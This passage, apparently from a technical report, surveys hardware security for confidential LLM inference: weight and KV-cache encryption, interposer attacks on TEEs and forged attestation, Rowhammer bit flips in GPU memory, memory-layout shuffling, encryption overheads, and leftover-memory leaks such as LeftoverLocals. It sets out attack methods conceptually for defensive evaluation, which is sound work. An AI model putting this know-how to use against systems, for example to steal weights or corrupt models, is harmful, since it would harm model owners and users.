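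The weights still need tags, but an accelerator reads them in long runs, so each tag can cover more data. With one 8-byte tag for every 512 bytes, the tags for Llama-3-8B take up 251 MB, or 1.6% of the model's size. The accelerator must also change the version number or the key whenever it loads another model. Otherwise, two models loaded at the same addresses would be encrypted with the same pads.

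The KV cache is harder to protect, because it grows with every token and the server keeps reusing its memory for different conversations. One version number per cache block would still be enough, because the GPU writes each address only once while a request holds the block. The number would have to go up whenever the block passes to another request, and no unit of encryption could contain data from two tokens. An H100 with room for 488,000 tokens has 30,500 cache blocks of 16 tokens, and their version numbers would take up 244 KB, which could fit on the chip. The accelerator would have to assign the numbers itself, because a hostile host could otherwise repeat one and make the accelerator reuse an encryption pad.

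MGX and GuardNN, which Hua, Umar and colleagues published in 2022, introduced the idea of deriving version numbers from what the accelerator is doing instead of storing one for every block. This works because neural networks use memory predictably. A general-purpose CPU cannot do the same because it cannot predict which data a program will overwrite.

SecNPU is a more recent design for language models. In some earlier NPU designs, the CPU managed the version numbers and tags. But the CPU and NPU use different addresses and block sizes, and the compiler rearranges the weights to suit the NPU, so the system had to recompute the tags after each transfer. SecNPU has a small table that translates between the two sets of addresses, and eight circuits that compute the tag of a 512-byte block in parallel.

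Peng and colleagues simulated ten language models with 1.1 to 9 billion weights. With their design, inference took 13.3% longer than with no protection, compared with 38.0% longer when the CPU checks the tags and 70.9% longer when the CPU does all the checking. Their design enlarges the chip by 1.63% and raises its power use by 6.6%.

These figures are hard to apply to a current GPU. The simulated chip resembles Google's first tensor processor, and its memory bandwidth, 20 GB per second over four channels, is a small fraction of an H100's. SecNPU also stores ordinary version numbers, with a 32 KB cache for them, instead of the single version number that would be enough for weights. The overhead of protecting weights alone could therefore be less than 13.3%.

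SecNPU gains some of its speed by checking data late. It transfers the tags while the NPU is processing the prompt and verifies them only when the model produces further tokens. If an attacker had altered the weights, the first token of the answer could reach the user before the NPU detected the change, although the delay doesn't expose the weights.

### Attacks on the memory bus

Makers of server CPUs gave up some of these protections to encrypt more memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* (2026) that SGX, Intel's older TEE for single programs, could encrypt up to 512 MB on PCs. Llama-3-8B is about 30 times that size. Intel's server version supports up to 1 TB, but its encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always has the same ciphertext. Server TEEs also lost protection against replay.

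In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that exploit these weaknesses. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory | TEEs affected | Hardware cost | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestation reports |
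| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD confidential VM |

Battering RAM is an active attack whose interposer behaves normally at first and later redirects memory accesses to other addresses, letting the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Intel, the researchers could read and write SGX-protected memory at will. With that access, an attacker could read the weights of a model running in an SGX enclave. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the attacker needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

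WireTap and TEE.fail only observe encrypted memory traffic. Because the encryption is deterministic, an attacker who knows which values a program is likely to write can build a dictionary of their ciphertexts and recognize them later. This works for cryptographic code that repeatedly uses a small table of known values. It would work badly for weights, because the processor writes them only once and each 16-byte AES block contains eight of them in a combination the attacker cannot guess. The greater danger to weights is the theft of attestation keys. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes, and Intel's own verification software accepted the reports they forged with it.

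TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). This makes the attack harder for an outsider with brief access to the machine, such as a repair technician, but not for a dishonest operator, who already controls the kernel and whom a TEE should keep out.

The manufacturers do not plan to fix the problem. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. The attacks will therefore probably remain possible for as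 long as these machines are in use.

Both companies thus take a narrower view than the Confidential Computing Consortium, and their view offers little to a model owner whose weights run on a customer's own machines.

### A genuine GPU report from another machine

None of the three attacks reads a GPU's memory. HBM has no slot for an interposer, so plaintext in HBM is better protected against this cheap kind of attack than ciphertext in ordinary memory modules. But NVIDIA's system depends on a confidential VM on the CPU, so TEE.fail still affects the GPU.

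A GPU's attestation report shows that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware, but not that the GPU is in the machine requesting the weights. The software in the confidential VM has to confirm that, and the CPU's attestation report is the evidence that this software can be trusted. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge the CPU's report, run any software, and present a report from a real GPU in another machine.

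Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own and passed the checks of two applications, one a front end for a language model. They were running the work without a TEE. A key server that accepted such evidence would release the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine. The researchers did not break the GPU's own protection or take a key from it.

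A design like Ascend-CC, in which the key goes straight to the accelerator, avoids this weakness. With NVIDIA's system, the model owner has to restrict which CPUs may receive secrets. Chuang and colleagues describe checking that the machine is in a secure cloud, or approving individual CPUs known to be in a safe place. Several blockchain projects that rely on TEEs are introducing such checks. The checks make the attack harder, but the model owner again has to trust whoever guards the building.

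### Bit flips in GPU memory

An attacker can also damage weights without reading them. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. If a program rapidly and repeatedly accesses one row of memory cells, charge can leak from neighboring rows and flip some of their bits. Researchers had known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in CPU memory for years before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a discrete graphics card.

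The experiment used an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. Its GDDR6 memory, unlike HBM, sits in separate chips around the processor. With error correction switched off, eight bits flipped across the four sections of memory tested. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU, and the attacker could influence where the victim's model was placed in memory.

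One flipped bit was enough to ruin an image-recognition model. A 16-bit floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction. The top bit of the exponent is 0 for any number between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all weights. Changing it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which distorts everything computed from it. Across five models, average accuracy fell from 71% to about 0.1% in the worst of 50 attempts for each model, and eight attempts on average were enough to destroy over 99% of the accuracy. Flips in the fraction had almost no effect.

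The team did not test language models. Llama 3's weights come in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a longer exponent, in which changing the same bit multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸. This seems likely to be at least as harmful, although a model with billions of weights might tolerate it in some places.

Since then, researchers have found ways to flip many more bits. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare the attacks published so far:

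| Attack | GPU | Bit flips per GB of memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

At the A6000 rates, an area of memory the size of Llama-3-8B's weights would contain about 260 vulnerable bits with GPUHammer and 1.8 million with GPUThor. These figures are extrapolated from a few sections of memory with error correction off.

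NVIDIA recommends error-correcting code (ECC) as the main defence. On these GPUs, ECC adds one byte of check data to every 16 bytes. This corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but three can go undetected or cause a wrong correction. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory. On a 48 GB A6000, that is about 3 GB, or room for roughly 24,000 tokens of Llama-3-8B's KV cache. GPUs with GDDR memory often have ECC off by default, and one cloud company used in GPUThor gave customers no way to turn it on.

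ECC stopped all the earlier attacks, but GPUThor causes enough bit flips for two or three to fall within the same 16 bytes. On an A6000 with ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error makes the GPU unusable until it restarts, and recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes.

The researchers also took control of the host computer despite ECC. A program without special rights corrupted the tables that translate GPU addresses, which gave it access to all GPU memory and then administrator rights on the host. This threatens the secrecy of weights as well as their accuracy. The attack has demanding conditions, however. The researchers had the GPU to themselves and needed about four days to find suitable bits in that particular card. The attack then took less than two minutes to gain access to GPU memory. They informed NVIDIA in April 2026, and the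 company asked them to withhold the results until late August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

The evidence for data-centre GPUs is more reassuring. GPUThor caused no flips on an A30, which has HBM2, or on newer cards such as the L4 and L40, and GPUHammer caused none on an A100. But HBM may still be vulnerable. Lin and colleagues cite tests on special equipment in which HBM2 chips began to flip bits after about 20,000 accesses, and attackers may not yet have found a pattern that gets past the GPUs' defences. The H100, which neither team tested, also corrects single-bit errors inside its memory chips, which could hide some flips.

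Confidential mode blocks the attack on another tenant's model because NVIDIA assigns the whole GPU to one confidential VM. The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU, so an ordinary user of a chat service, who can only send prompts, can't carry out the attack. The risk is greatest when an operator lets several customers run their own programs on one workstation GPU.

Resident weights are more exposed than user data because they stay in one place for so long. A bit flip in the weights affects every answer until the service reloads the model, while a flip in the KV cache affects only one conversation. Since weights should never change, the server can compute a checksum at loading and compare it from time to time. An H100 reads all of Llama-3-8B in under 5 milliseconds, so an hourly check would take less than half a second even if computing the checksum took a hundred times as long as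 reading the weights. This would limit how long a damaged model stays in service. Tags on every block, as in SecNPU, would detect the change at the next read.

### Shuffling the memory layout

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues at Georgia Tech presented in June 2026, is meant to protect model weights from attackers who manage to copy a GPU's memory despite access controls. It scatters the weights instead of encrypting them, so that a copy is hard to reassemble.

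A program on a GPU uses virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical pages of 2 MB. PyTorch, the software library beneath vLLM, normally places neighbouring parts of a model on neighbouring pages. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, Jain and colleagues found that 91% of the address ranges were contiguous in physical memory. CloakLM reduces this to 2.4% by moving the pages to random physical locations and updating the address translation. The model runs as before because its virtual addresses stay the same. CloakLM also loads the layers in random order and fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

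To test the design, the researchers copied GPU memory with a previously published method. They joined neighbouring pages into segments and tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. They could rebuild models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time with it, because its 32 pages can be arranged in about 10³⁵ orders. The extra PCIe traffic also increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes.

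These results show only that CloakLM defeats one method of reconstruction. Each page still contains about a million readable weights in their original order, so a cleverer attacker would not have to guess the whole arrangement at once. If the secret model were a fine-tuned version of a public one, for example, the attacker could probably identify each page by comparing it with the public weights. Jain and colleagues did not test such attacks, and they acknowledge that determined attackers may find a way around the defence. They aim to make reconstruction cost more than training an equivalent model from scratch, but an eight-hour test is far too short to show that they have done so.

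Shuffling only once has little effect on performance. For the 8-billion-weight Llama, shuffling takes 1.6 seconds and the PCIe traffic adds about 9 seconds to loading, with no measurable slowdown afterwards. Repeated shuffling would also hinder an attacker who copies memory bit by bit over a long period. Jain and colleagues report stable performance with one shuffle every 1,500 iterations. But the L40S cards they used take about 19 milliseconds just to read this model's weights once. If an iteration is one pass through the weights, 1,500 iterations take at least 28 seconds, so a 1.6-second pause for shuffling could slow the system by up to 6%.

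CloakLM also assumes the operating system, hypervisor and GPU driver are trustworthy. The driver tracks where every page is, so an operator who controls it can undo the shuffling. The design helps against a neighbouring machine or a hostile device on the same hardware, but not against the privileged host software that TEEs are meant to exclude. It also scatters only the weights, not users' data in the KV cache.

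Jain and colleagues recommend combining CloakLM with confidential computing, where it could make weights harder to recover if someone succeeded in probing the HBM. They have not tried this combination. The L40S has no confidential mode, and its memory is GDDR6, not HBM as the paper says.

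## Moving each query in and out of protected memory

Weights move from the CPU to the accelerator once, but each query requires transfers in both directions. On NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, all data passes through a staging buffer in encrypted form, because the GPU cannot read the confidential VM's private memory and the operator controls everything between the two.

### One prompt in, one token out

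The 2,000-token prompt from the earlier example makes the trip as follows:

1. The user's device encrypts the prompt and sends it over the network to the confidential VM.
2. Software in the VM decrypts the prompt and turns it into 8 KB of token numbers in the VM's private memory.
3. NVIDIA's driver, also in the VM, encrypts the numbers with AES-GCM and writes the result to the staging buffer.
4. A copy engine in the GPU fetches the encrypted data by DMA, checks the tag, and decrypts the data into the compute protected region.
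5. The GPU runs the model and chooses a token.
6. The copy engine encrypts the token's number and writes it to the staging buffer.
7. The driver copies the encrypted number into private memory, checks the tag and decrypts it.
8. The CPU converts the number to text, encrypts the text for the user and sends it.

Steps 5 to 8 repeat for every token of the answer. The CPU also sends commands to the GPU for each pass, and these need protection too because they determine what the GPU does with the data.

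*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, from IBM and Ohio State, had to infer part of this sequence because NVIDIA has not published the source code of the software that carries prompts. It did so partly from which keys the software used when it called OpenSSL, a public encryption library. Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential AI found supporting evidence for the return path in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They counted 17,505 decryption calls while 8.25 GiB left the GPU. Each call handled about half a megabyte, which matches the size of the driver's staging buffers.

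### Keys and counters

When the GPU starts in confidential mode, the driver and the GPU's control processor agree on a shared secret and derive all their other keys from it. The IBM and Ohio State team listed 44 keys on an H100. The eight copy engines use 32 of them. Each engine has one pair of keys for applications and another for the driver's core, and each pair has one key for data entering the GPU and one for data leaving it. The other 12 keys protect commands, small transfers, error reports and memory clearing.

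Using a separate key for each direction helps satisfy GCM's rule that a starting value must never repeat under the same key. Each side derives the starting value from a counter that it increases after every message. If both directions used one key, the first message into the GPU and the first message out could have the same starting value. The host could also send the VM's own message back to the VM as if it came from the GPU.

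The counters also prevent replay. If the host puts an old encrypted prompt back in the staging buffer, the GPU's counter has since increased, so the tag no longer matches and the GPU rejects the message. Several command channels can share a copy engine's keys while keeping their own counters, so those counters must also start at different values.

These keys belong to the copy engines, not to the users, so everyone whose prompts go through the same serving process shares them.

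### What the host can still observe

The IBM and Ohio State team examined six data paths on the H100 and found at least a minor leak in five. They could not assess the sixth, which carries prompts.

| Data path | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the control processor | Message headers and queue positions; the host may be able to repeat, reorder or skip commands |
| Small transfers through the control processor | Approximate size, from the time a transfer takes |
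| Memory fault reports | That a new fault has occurred |
| Unified memory (one set of addresses for CPU and GPU) | Queue positions and completion signals of a set-up channel |
| Memory clearing | The commands, and completion signals that the host could alter |
| Prompts, answers, weights and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The host can easily find the control processor's command queue. The queue comes with a table of memory addresses whose first entry is the table's own address, so the host can scan memory page by page for a value that equals its own location. The host can then read the headers, although the contents of the commands stay encrypted. If a header shows that a command has more than one part, the host can infer the type of command with high accuracy.

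The researchers looked for timing leaks by recording 4,394 small transfers over the life of one confidential VM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, but sizes within the smaller range were hard to tell apart. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and hiding the timing differences.

None of these leaks exposes the text of a prompt. But GCM does not hide the length of a message, so a host watching the staging buffer could probably estimate how long a prompt is and count the passes that produce the answer. If the server processed many users' requests together, the host would find it harder to link either measurement to a particular user.

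### Why commands cost more than data

Encrypting the prompt takes almost no time. Asad and Grunseid's measurements on a B200, a Blackwell GPU, imply about 30 microseconds for an 8 KB transfer, most of which is fixed overhead. Copies out of the GPU take a similar amount of time. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured about 40 microseconds for a 32-byte copy, compared with 17 without protection. At that rate, the copies for a 500-token answer take 20 milliseconds in total, spread over several seconds.

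The commands add more overhead. The CPU has to tell the GPU to run each of the small programs, called kernels, that make up a pass through the model. (These are unrelated to an operating system's kernel.) Asad and Grunseid found that launching one kernel took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) had already identified slower kernel launches and encrypted transfers as the main sources of overhead on the H100.

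CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, can record a sequence of kernels as a graph. The CPU can then start the whole sequence with a single command, which reduces the number of submissions. But vLLM normally records a pass in pieces, with a break at every attention layer, so many submissions remain.

Asad and Grunseid's main example is Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, running on vLLM with one B200 and eight requests at a time. The server produced 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it. Each pass produces eight tokens, one per request, so:

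time per pass without protection = 8 / 1,772 = 4.51 ms

time per pass with protection = 8 / 1,179 = 6.79 ms

added time = 2.28 ms, or about 185 submissions at just over 12 µs each

The added time is half the length of an unprotected pass. It stays about the same as the server takes on more requests, while the pass gets longer, so Asad and Grunseid expect it to be about 15% of the length of an unprotected pass at the batch sizes of a busy service.

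They present the figure of 185 as proof that their cost model predicts real performance, but they calculated it from the gap it is meant to explain. Counting the submissions directly would be a better test. Their simplified test program, which submitted 181 kernels per pass, fits the model less well. It ran 3.71 ms slower in confidential mode, or about 20 microseconds per kernel. Recording the whole pass as one graph reduced the difference to 0.09 ms, so submissions clearly matter, but 12 microseconds is too low as a general figure. Asad and Grunseid themselves call it a floor, and they measured about 31 microseconds per launch with eight GPUs in confidential mode.

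### Waiting for the token to come back

The largest performance losses occur when the CPU has to wait for each token. A serving program normally requests a copy of the new token and prepares the next pass while the copy is under way. In confidential mode, the same request blocks the CPU until the copy has finished, so the next pass isn't ready in time and the GPU sits idle.

Asad and Grunseid measured this effect with SGLang, another popular serving program, and Qwen3-8B on one B200. Without a patch, throughput fell by 34.4% with 16 simultaneous requests and by 38.9% with 64. With 64 requests, GPU utilization fell from 74% to 57%, and the time per token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 ms.

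The patch moves the copy to a separate worker thread. The worker still has to wait, but the main thread can prepare the next pass in the meantime. In one comparison this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, the same as without protection. With the patch and full CUDA graphs, throughput differed from that of an unprotected server by less than 1% for 1 to 32 simultaneous requests.

That last result comes from Qwen2.5-72B, a model nine times as large as the one in the unpatched test. A larger model takes longer per pass, so any fixed delay is a smaller share of the total. When Asad and Grunseid varied the lengths of the prompts and answers, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. The patch evidently removes most of the problem, but a loss under 1% is a favourable case.

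Yin and Wang, who work for the confidential-computing company Phala, disagree about the cause. Using vLLM on a B300, a newer Blackwell GPU, they lost 13 to 27% of throughput in most of their token-generation tests. In one test, their profiler showed that nearly all the extra time was spent on six small copies per pass, each taking 1.4 ms instead of 0.03 ms. They ruled out kernel launches as the cause. Reusing memory for the copies didn't help, but changing the scheduling did, so the CPU may have been waiting during the copies for some other reason.

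Turning off overlapped scheduling, which takes one command-line option, recovered 57% of the loss in Yin and Wang's main test. With a worker thread and 512 simultaneous requests, the server reached 92% of its unprotected speed. By their own figures, this closed about half of the gap, though they describe it as closing 92%.

### Encrypted links between GPUs

Models that span several GPUs commonly use tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs repeatedly exchange partial results over NVLink and add them up. Hopper GPUs leave these links unencrypted and rely on giving a whole group of GPUs and switches to one customer. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the links and no longer treat the switches as trusted, so the GPUs have to add up the partial results, which the switches can otherwise do.

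In Asad and Grunseid's tests, encrypted NVLink lost 10 to 18% of its bandwidth, and the delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The effect on a well-configured service was much smaller, because the GPUs spend most of their time on other work. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion weights, with 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and 32 simultaneous requests. Eight GPUs lost 2.8% of their throughput in one session and 3.6% in another, while four GPUs lost 1.5%. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so there is little reason to use more than four for this model.

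The loss is larger for short answers, reaching 14.4% on eight GPUs with 256-token answers. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, and this stage makes up more of the total work when the answer is short. Long prompts can also increase the loss if the attention calculation is split between GPUs. In another test with that arrangement, the loss grew from 9.0% for 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% for 32,000-token ones.

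Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining loss to encryption, but Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found nearly the same delay without encryption. Confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, whose links are unencrypted. Much of the delay must therefore come from setting up each exchange. Verma and Drean suspect NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect.

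Encrypted links also leave a gap in attestation. Yin and Wang point out that a program on the host configures the switches, and that customers cannot verify this program or the routes it sets.

### Two speeds for the same copy

Asad and Grunseid report two very different speeds for encrypted copies from the CPU to a GPU and do not explain the difference. One is about 10 GB per second, from tests on a single GPU. The other, reported alongside the four-GPU tests, is 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection.

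The test method alone could account for much of it. On one machine with RTX Pro 6000 GPUs, Yin and Wang measured about 11.5 GB per second with one test program and 5 with another. The type of memory matters too. Programs often use pinned memory, which the operating system does not move, because a GPU can normally fetch data from it directly. Confidential mode removes this advantage. On a B300 in that mode, Verma and Drean measured 4 to 11 GB per second from pinned memory and 15 from ordinary memory. Without protection, the speeds were 55.7 and 19.2 respectively. Asad and Grunseid's 51.6 therefore almost certainly came from pinned memory, and the 3.5 reported with it probably did too.

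Two other factors may contribute. Only about one CPU core encrypts data for each GPU at a time, and in Asad and Grunseid's tests the speed fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB per second when 16 threads competed for it. Commands also take longer when several GPUs are in confidential mode, and a large copy consists of many half-megabyte pieces. The figures most likely differ because the slower one comes from a different program, using pinned memory in a multi-GPU configuration, but only repeating both tests on the same set-up could confirm this.

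The difference in speed hardly matters for an 8 KB prompt, but moving that prompt's 262 MB KV cache would take 26 ms at the higher speed and 75 ms at the lower.

### How the benchmarks compare

The H100 study of July 2026 found larger losses than the patched Blackwell tests. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on Google's cloud for Anonym, a company owned by Mozilla. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they divide the difference by the confidential server's throughput, which is the lower figure. Dividing by the unprotected server's throughput, as the other studies do, gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%.

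Their time to first token rose by 21.8% and 27.8%, but these figures are a poor guide to the delay on a normal service. Even without protection, the average wait for Mistral-7B was 280 seconds. The test sent 10 requests per second to a server that completed about 1.5 per second in the study's other experiment, so requests spent most of that time in a queue. The study also shows how a modest loss of capacity can become a long delay. With 32 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the median wait was 20.8 seconds on the confidential server, which had reached its limit, and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one, which had not.

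NVIDIA ran its own test on B300 GPUs with a patched version of SGLang and Qwen3.5-397B. Throughput fell by 2.0 to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts and by 1.0 to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts. NVIDIA calls performance "nearly identical (up to 98%)", but that figure describes the better results.

At the other extreme, *EnclaveX* reports a throughput overhead of 35 to 62.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on an H200. The time between tokens rose by 35.2% at the low end, which suggests that this study also divided by the confidential throughput. If so, throughput actually fell by about 26 to 39%. The study used an early-2025 version of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving program. Verma and Drean found that a recent version adapted to confidential mode can reduce the added time per token to about 1%.

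| Who measured | GPUs | Software and model | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, Confidential AI | 1 B200 | SGLang, unpatched; Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, Confidential AI | 1 B200 | SGLang, patched; Qwen2.5-72B | Under 1% in the main test |
| Asad and Grunseid, Confidential AI | 4 or 8 B200 | SGLang, patched; MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% or 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | SGLang, patched; Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |
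| Yin and Wang, Phala | 1 B300 | vLLM; several models | 13–28% when generating at full load |
| Verma and Drean, Tinfoil | 1 B300 | vLLM; Gemma 4 31B | 11–22% |
| Wang and colleagues, Anonym | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0–17.5% |
| *EnclaveX* | 1 H200 | TensorRT-LLM; Llama-3.1-8B | Probably 26–39% |

Confidential AI, NVIDIA, Phala and Tinfoil all sell confidential computing, so they benefit if customers believe that it barely reduces performance. Three of them nevertheless published large performance losses for unpatched software, which makes those figures more credible. Confidential AI and NVIDIA reported the smallest losses, and a customer should repeat those tests with its own model and typical prompts. An operator also has to check that its serving program includes the patches, because they seem to affect performance more than the choice of GPU does.

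### Giving the GPU direct access to private memory

The staging buffer is necessary only because the GPU cannot access the confidential VM's private memory. TDISP, an industry standard for trusted devices, makes that access possible. The CPU's security software authenticates the GPU and passes the evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the device. If the VM accepts it, the IOMMU lets the GPU read and write the VM's private memory by DMA. Circuits at both ends of the PCIe link encrypt the traffic. Intel's version is called TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

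With this arrangement, the GPU could fetch the prompt's token numbers straight from private memory, and the CPU would not have to encrypt them in software. Copies should be able to run in the background again, which would make the worker-thread patch much less important. The command queues could move to private memory, where the host could not see them. A GPU and a network card could also transfer data directly. Confidential mode currently blocks such transfers, which makes it harder to process prompts on one server and generate the answers on another.

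TDISP would not remove the overhead of exchanges between GPUs or stop attacks on the CPU's memory bus. It also requires more trust in the GPU. The GPU now receives only what the driver puts in the staging buffer, but a GPU accepted under TDISP can access private memory directly, so a flaw in its firmware could do more damage.

Deployment has been slow because every part of the machine has to support the standard. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that this includes any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU. Intel says its Xeon 6 processors support TDX Connect, but it expected operating systems and devices to be ready in late 2025 at the earliest. NVIDIA's August release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) still listed a bounce buffer for every supported single-GPU mode, including those for Blackwell. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*,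 this was still the case with NVIDIA's later 590 driver. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, with the rest planned for later versions. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support they would need was not yet shipping for their B200 system.

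## Clearing memory after a query or a session

When a program frees memory, the system usually just marks the region as available. Marking is quick regardless of the region's size, while erasing takes longer for larger regions. Fast software therefore leaves the old contents in place until something else overwrites them. This is mostly harmless on a CPU, because the operating system fills memory with zeros before another program receives it. GPU drivers manage the GPU's memory outside the operating system's control, and for years many of them did not guarantee that memory would be cleared between programs.

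### Leftover data before language models

*CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) tested two NVIDIA GPUs, a Tesla C2050 for servers and a GeForce GT 640 for home computers. One program allocated GPU memory, wrote known values to it and ended. A second program, with no special privileges, then allocated the same amount, read it without writing anything first, and recovered all the values. When it allocated a different amount, it recovered only some of them.

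The researchers then attacked a public GPU program for AES encryption while it encrypted two chapters of the *Divine Comedy*. About 30% of attempts on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla recovered either the text or parts of the key, though the attacker had to know part of the key beforehand to recognise it. The test showed that encrypting data on a GPU can leave the original text in GPU memory.

Raw memory is hard to interpret because nothing in it records where an image starts or how wide it is. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to recover images despite this. Neighbouring rows of an image look alike, so its data nearly repeats at an interval equal to the width, and a Fourier transform can find that interval. The method recovered all 29 test photographs, as well as parts of web pages, tabs and the address bar from Google Chrome.

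In a repeat of the test, two virtual machines took turns on one graphics card. The attacker recovered 25 of the 29 photographs completely and two partially. Shutting down the victim's virtual machine had not erased the card's memory, because the physical computer stayed on and nothing reset the card. If a cloud operator passes a card from one tenant to the next without resetting it, the new tenant could recover the previous tenant's data in the same way.

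### LeftoverLocals

Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, applied the idea to language models. They examined local memory (which NVIDIA calls shared memory), a small, fast memory inside each of a GPU's compute units. Kernels copy values there that they need repeatedly. On vulnerable GPUs, a kernel could read data left there by the previous kernel, even if another user had run it. The attack code was fewer than ten lines long and required only permission to run ordinary GPU programs.

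An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, so the attacker could collect about 5.5 MB per GPU invocation. Sorensen and Khlaaf put the total at 181 MB per query for a model with 7 billion weights in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on personal computers. That is 5.5 MB for each of the model's 33 layers, so the total seems to cover a single pass, and an answer of many tokens would expose more.

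The attack turns these fragments into text in three steps:

1. The attacker collects about 80 MB of weights over one pass and compares them with public models to identify the one in use.
2. The attacker looks for the input to the model's last layer, a list of numbers small enough to fit in local memory whole.
3. The attacker multiplies this input by the last layer's weights, taken from the public copy, and obtains the token that the victim's model produced.

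The recovered answer had some missing, repeated and wrong words but was easy to follow. However, Sorensen and Khlaaf made the demonstration easier by assuming that identifying the model would be straightforward and by replacing llama.cpp's multiplication routine with a more conventional one that keeps the whole input in local memory. The last step also requires a public model, so the attack in this form would not reveal the answers of a model with secret weights.

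The researchers tested GPUs from seven vendors. The table shows what they and Google found, and how matters stood on 1 February 2024.

| Vendor | GPUs that leaked | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (3rd generation), MacBook Air (M2) | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips; the iPad appeared patched, the MacBook Air did not |
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT and RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | Devices still vulnerable; AMD was considering what to do |
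| Qualcomm | Phones with Snapdragon 835 and 8 Gen 2 | Firmware update for some devices |
| Imagination | Some models, according to Google | Fix released in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA, Arm | None | Both companies confirmed that their devices were not vulnerable |
| Intel | None | No reply |

NVIDIA had evidently changed something since 2013, when Di Pietro and colleagues read leftover local memory on both NVIDIA cards they tested. Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that the company learned of the problem from that earlier research.

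Clearing can also come too late. Mesa, an open-source driver, cleared local memory on AMD GPUs after each computation, but in a separate kernel. An attacker's kernel could enter the queue between the two and read the data before it was cleared. To prevent this, the GPU has to compute and clear in one step that no other kernel can interrupt.

Sorensen and Khlaaf thought large clouds were less exposed because these clouds seldom let customers share a GPU in this way, but the researchers could not confirm this. The leak did occur on Linux servers with several users, even when each user's program ran in its own container.

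### When to clear

The later a system clears memory, the more people and programs have a chance to read it.

| When the system clears | Who could read the data until then | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| After each query | Code in the serving process, or an intruder who controls it | Usually seconds, while the query runs |
| At the end of a session | The serving process or an intruder, including during pauses between questions | Minutes or hours |
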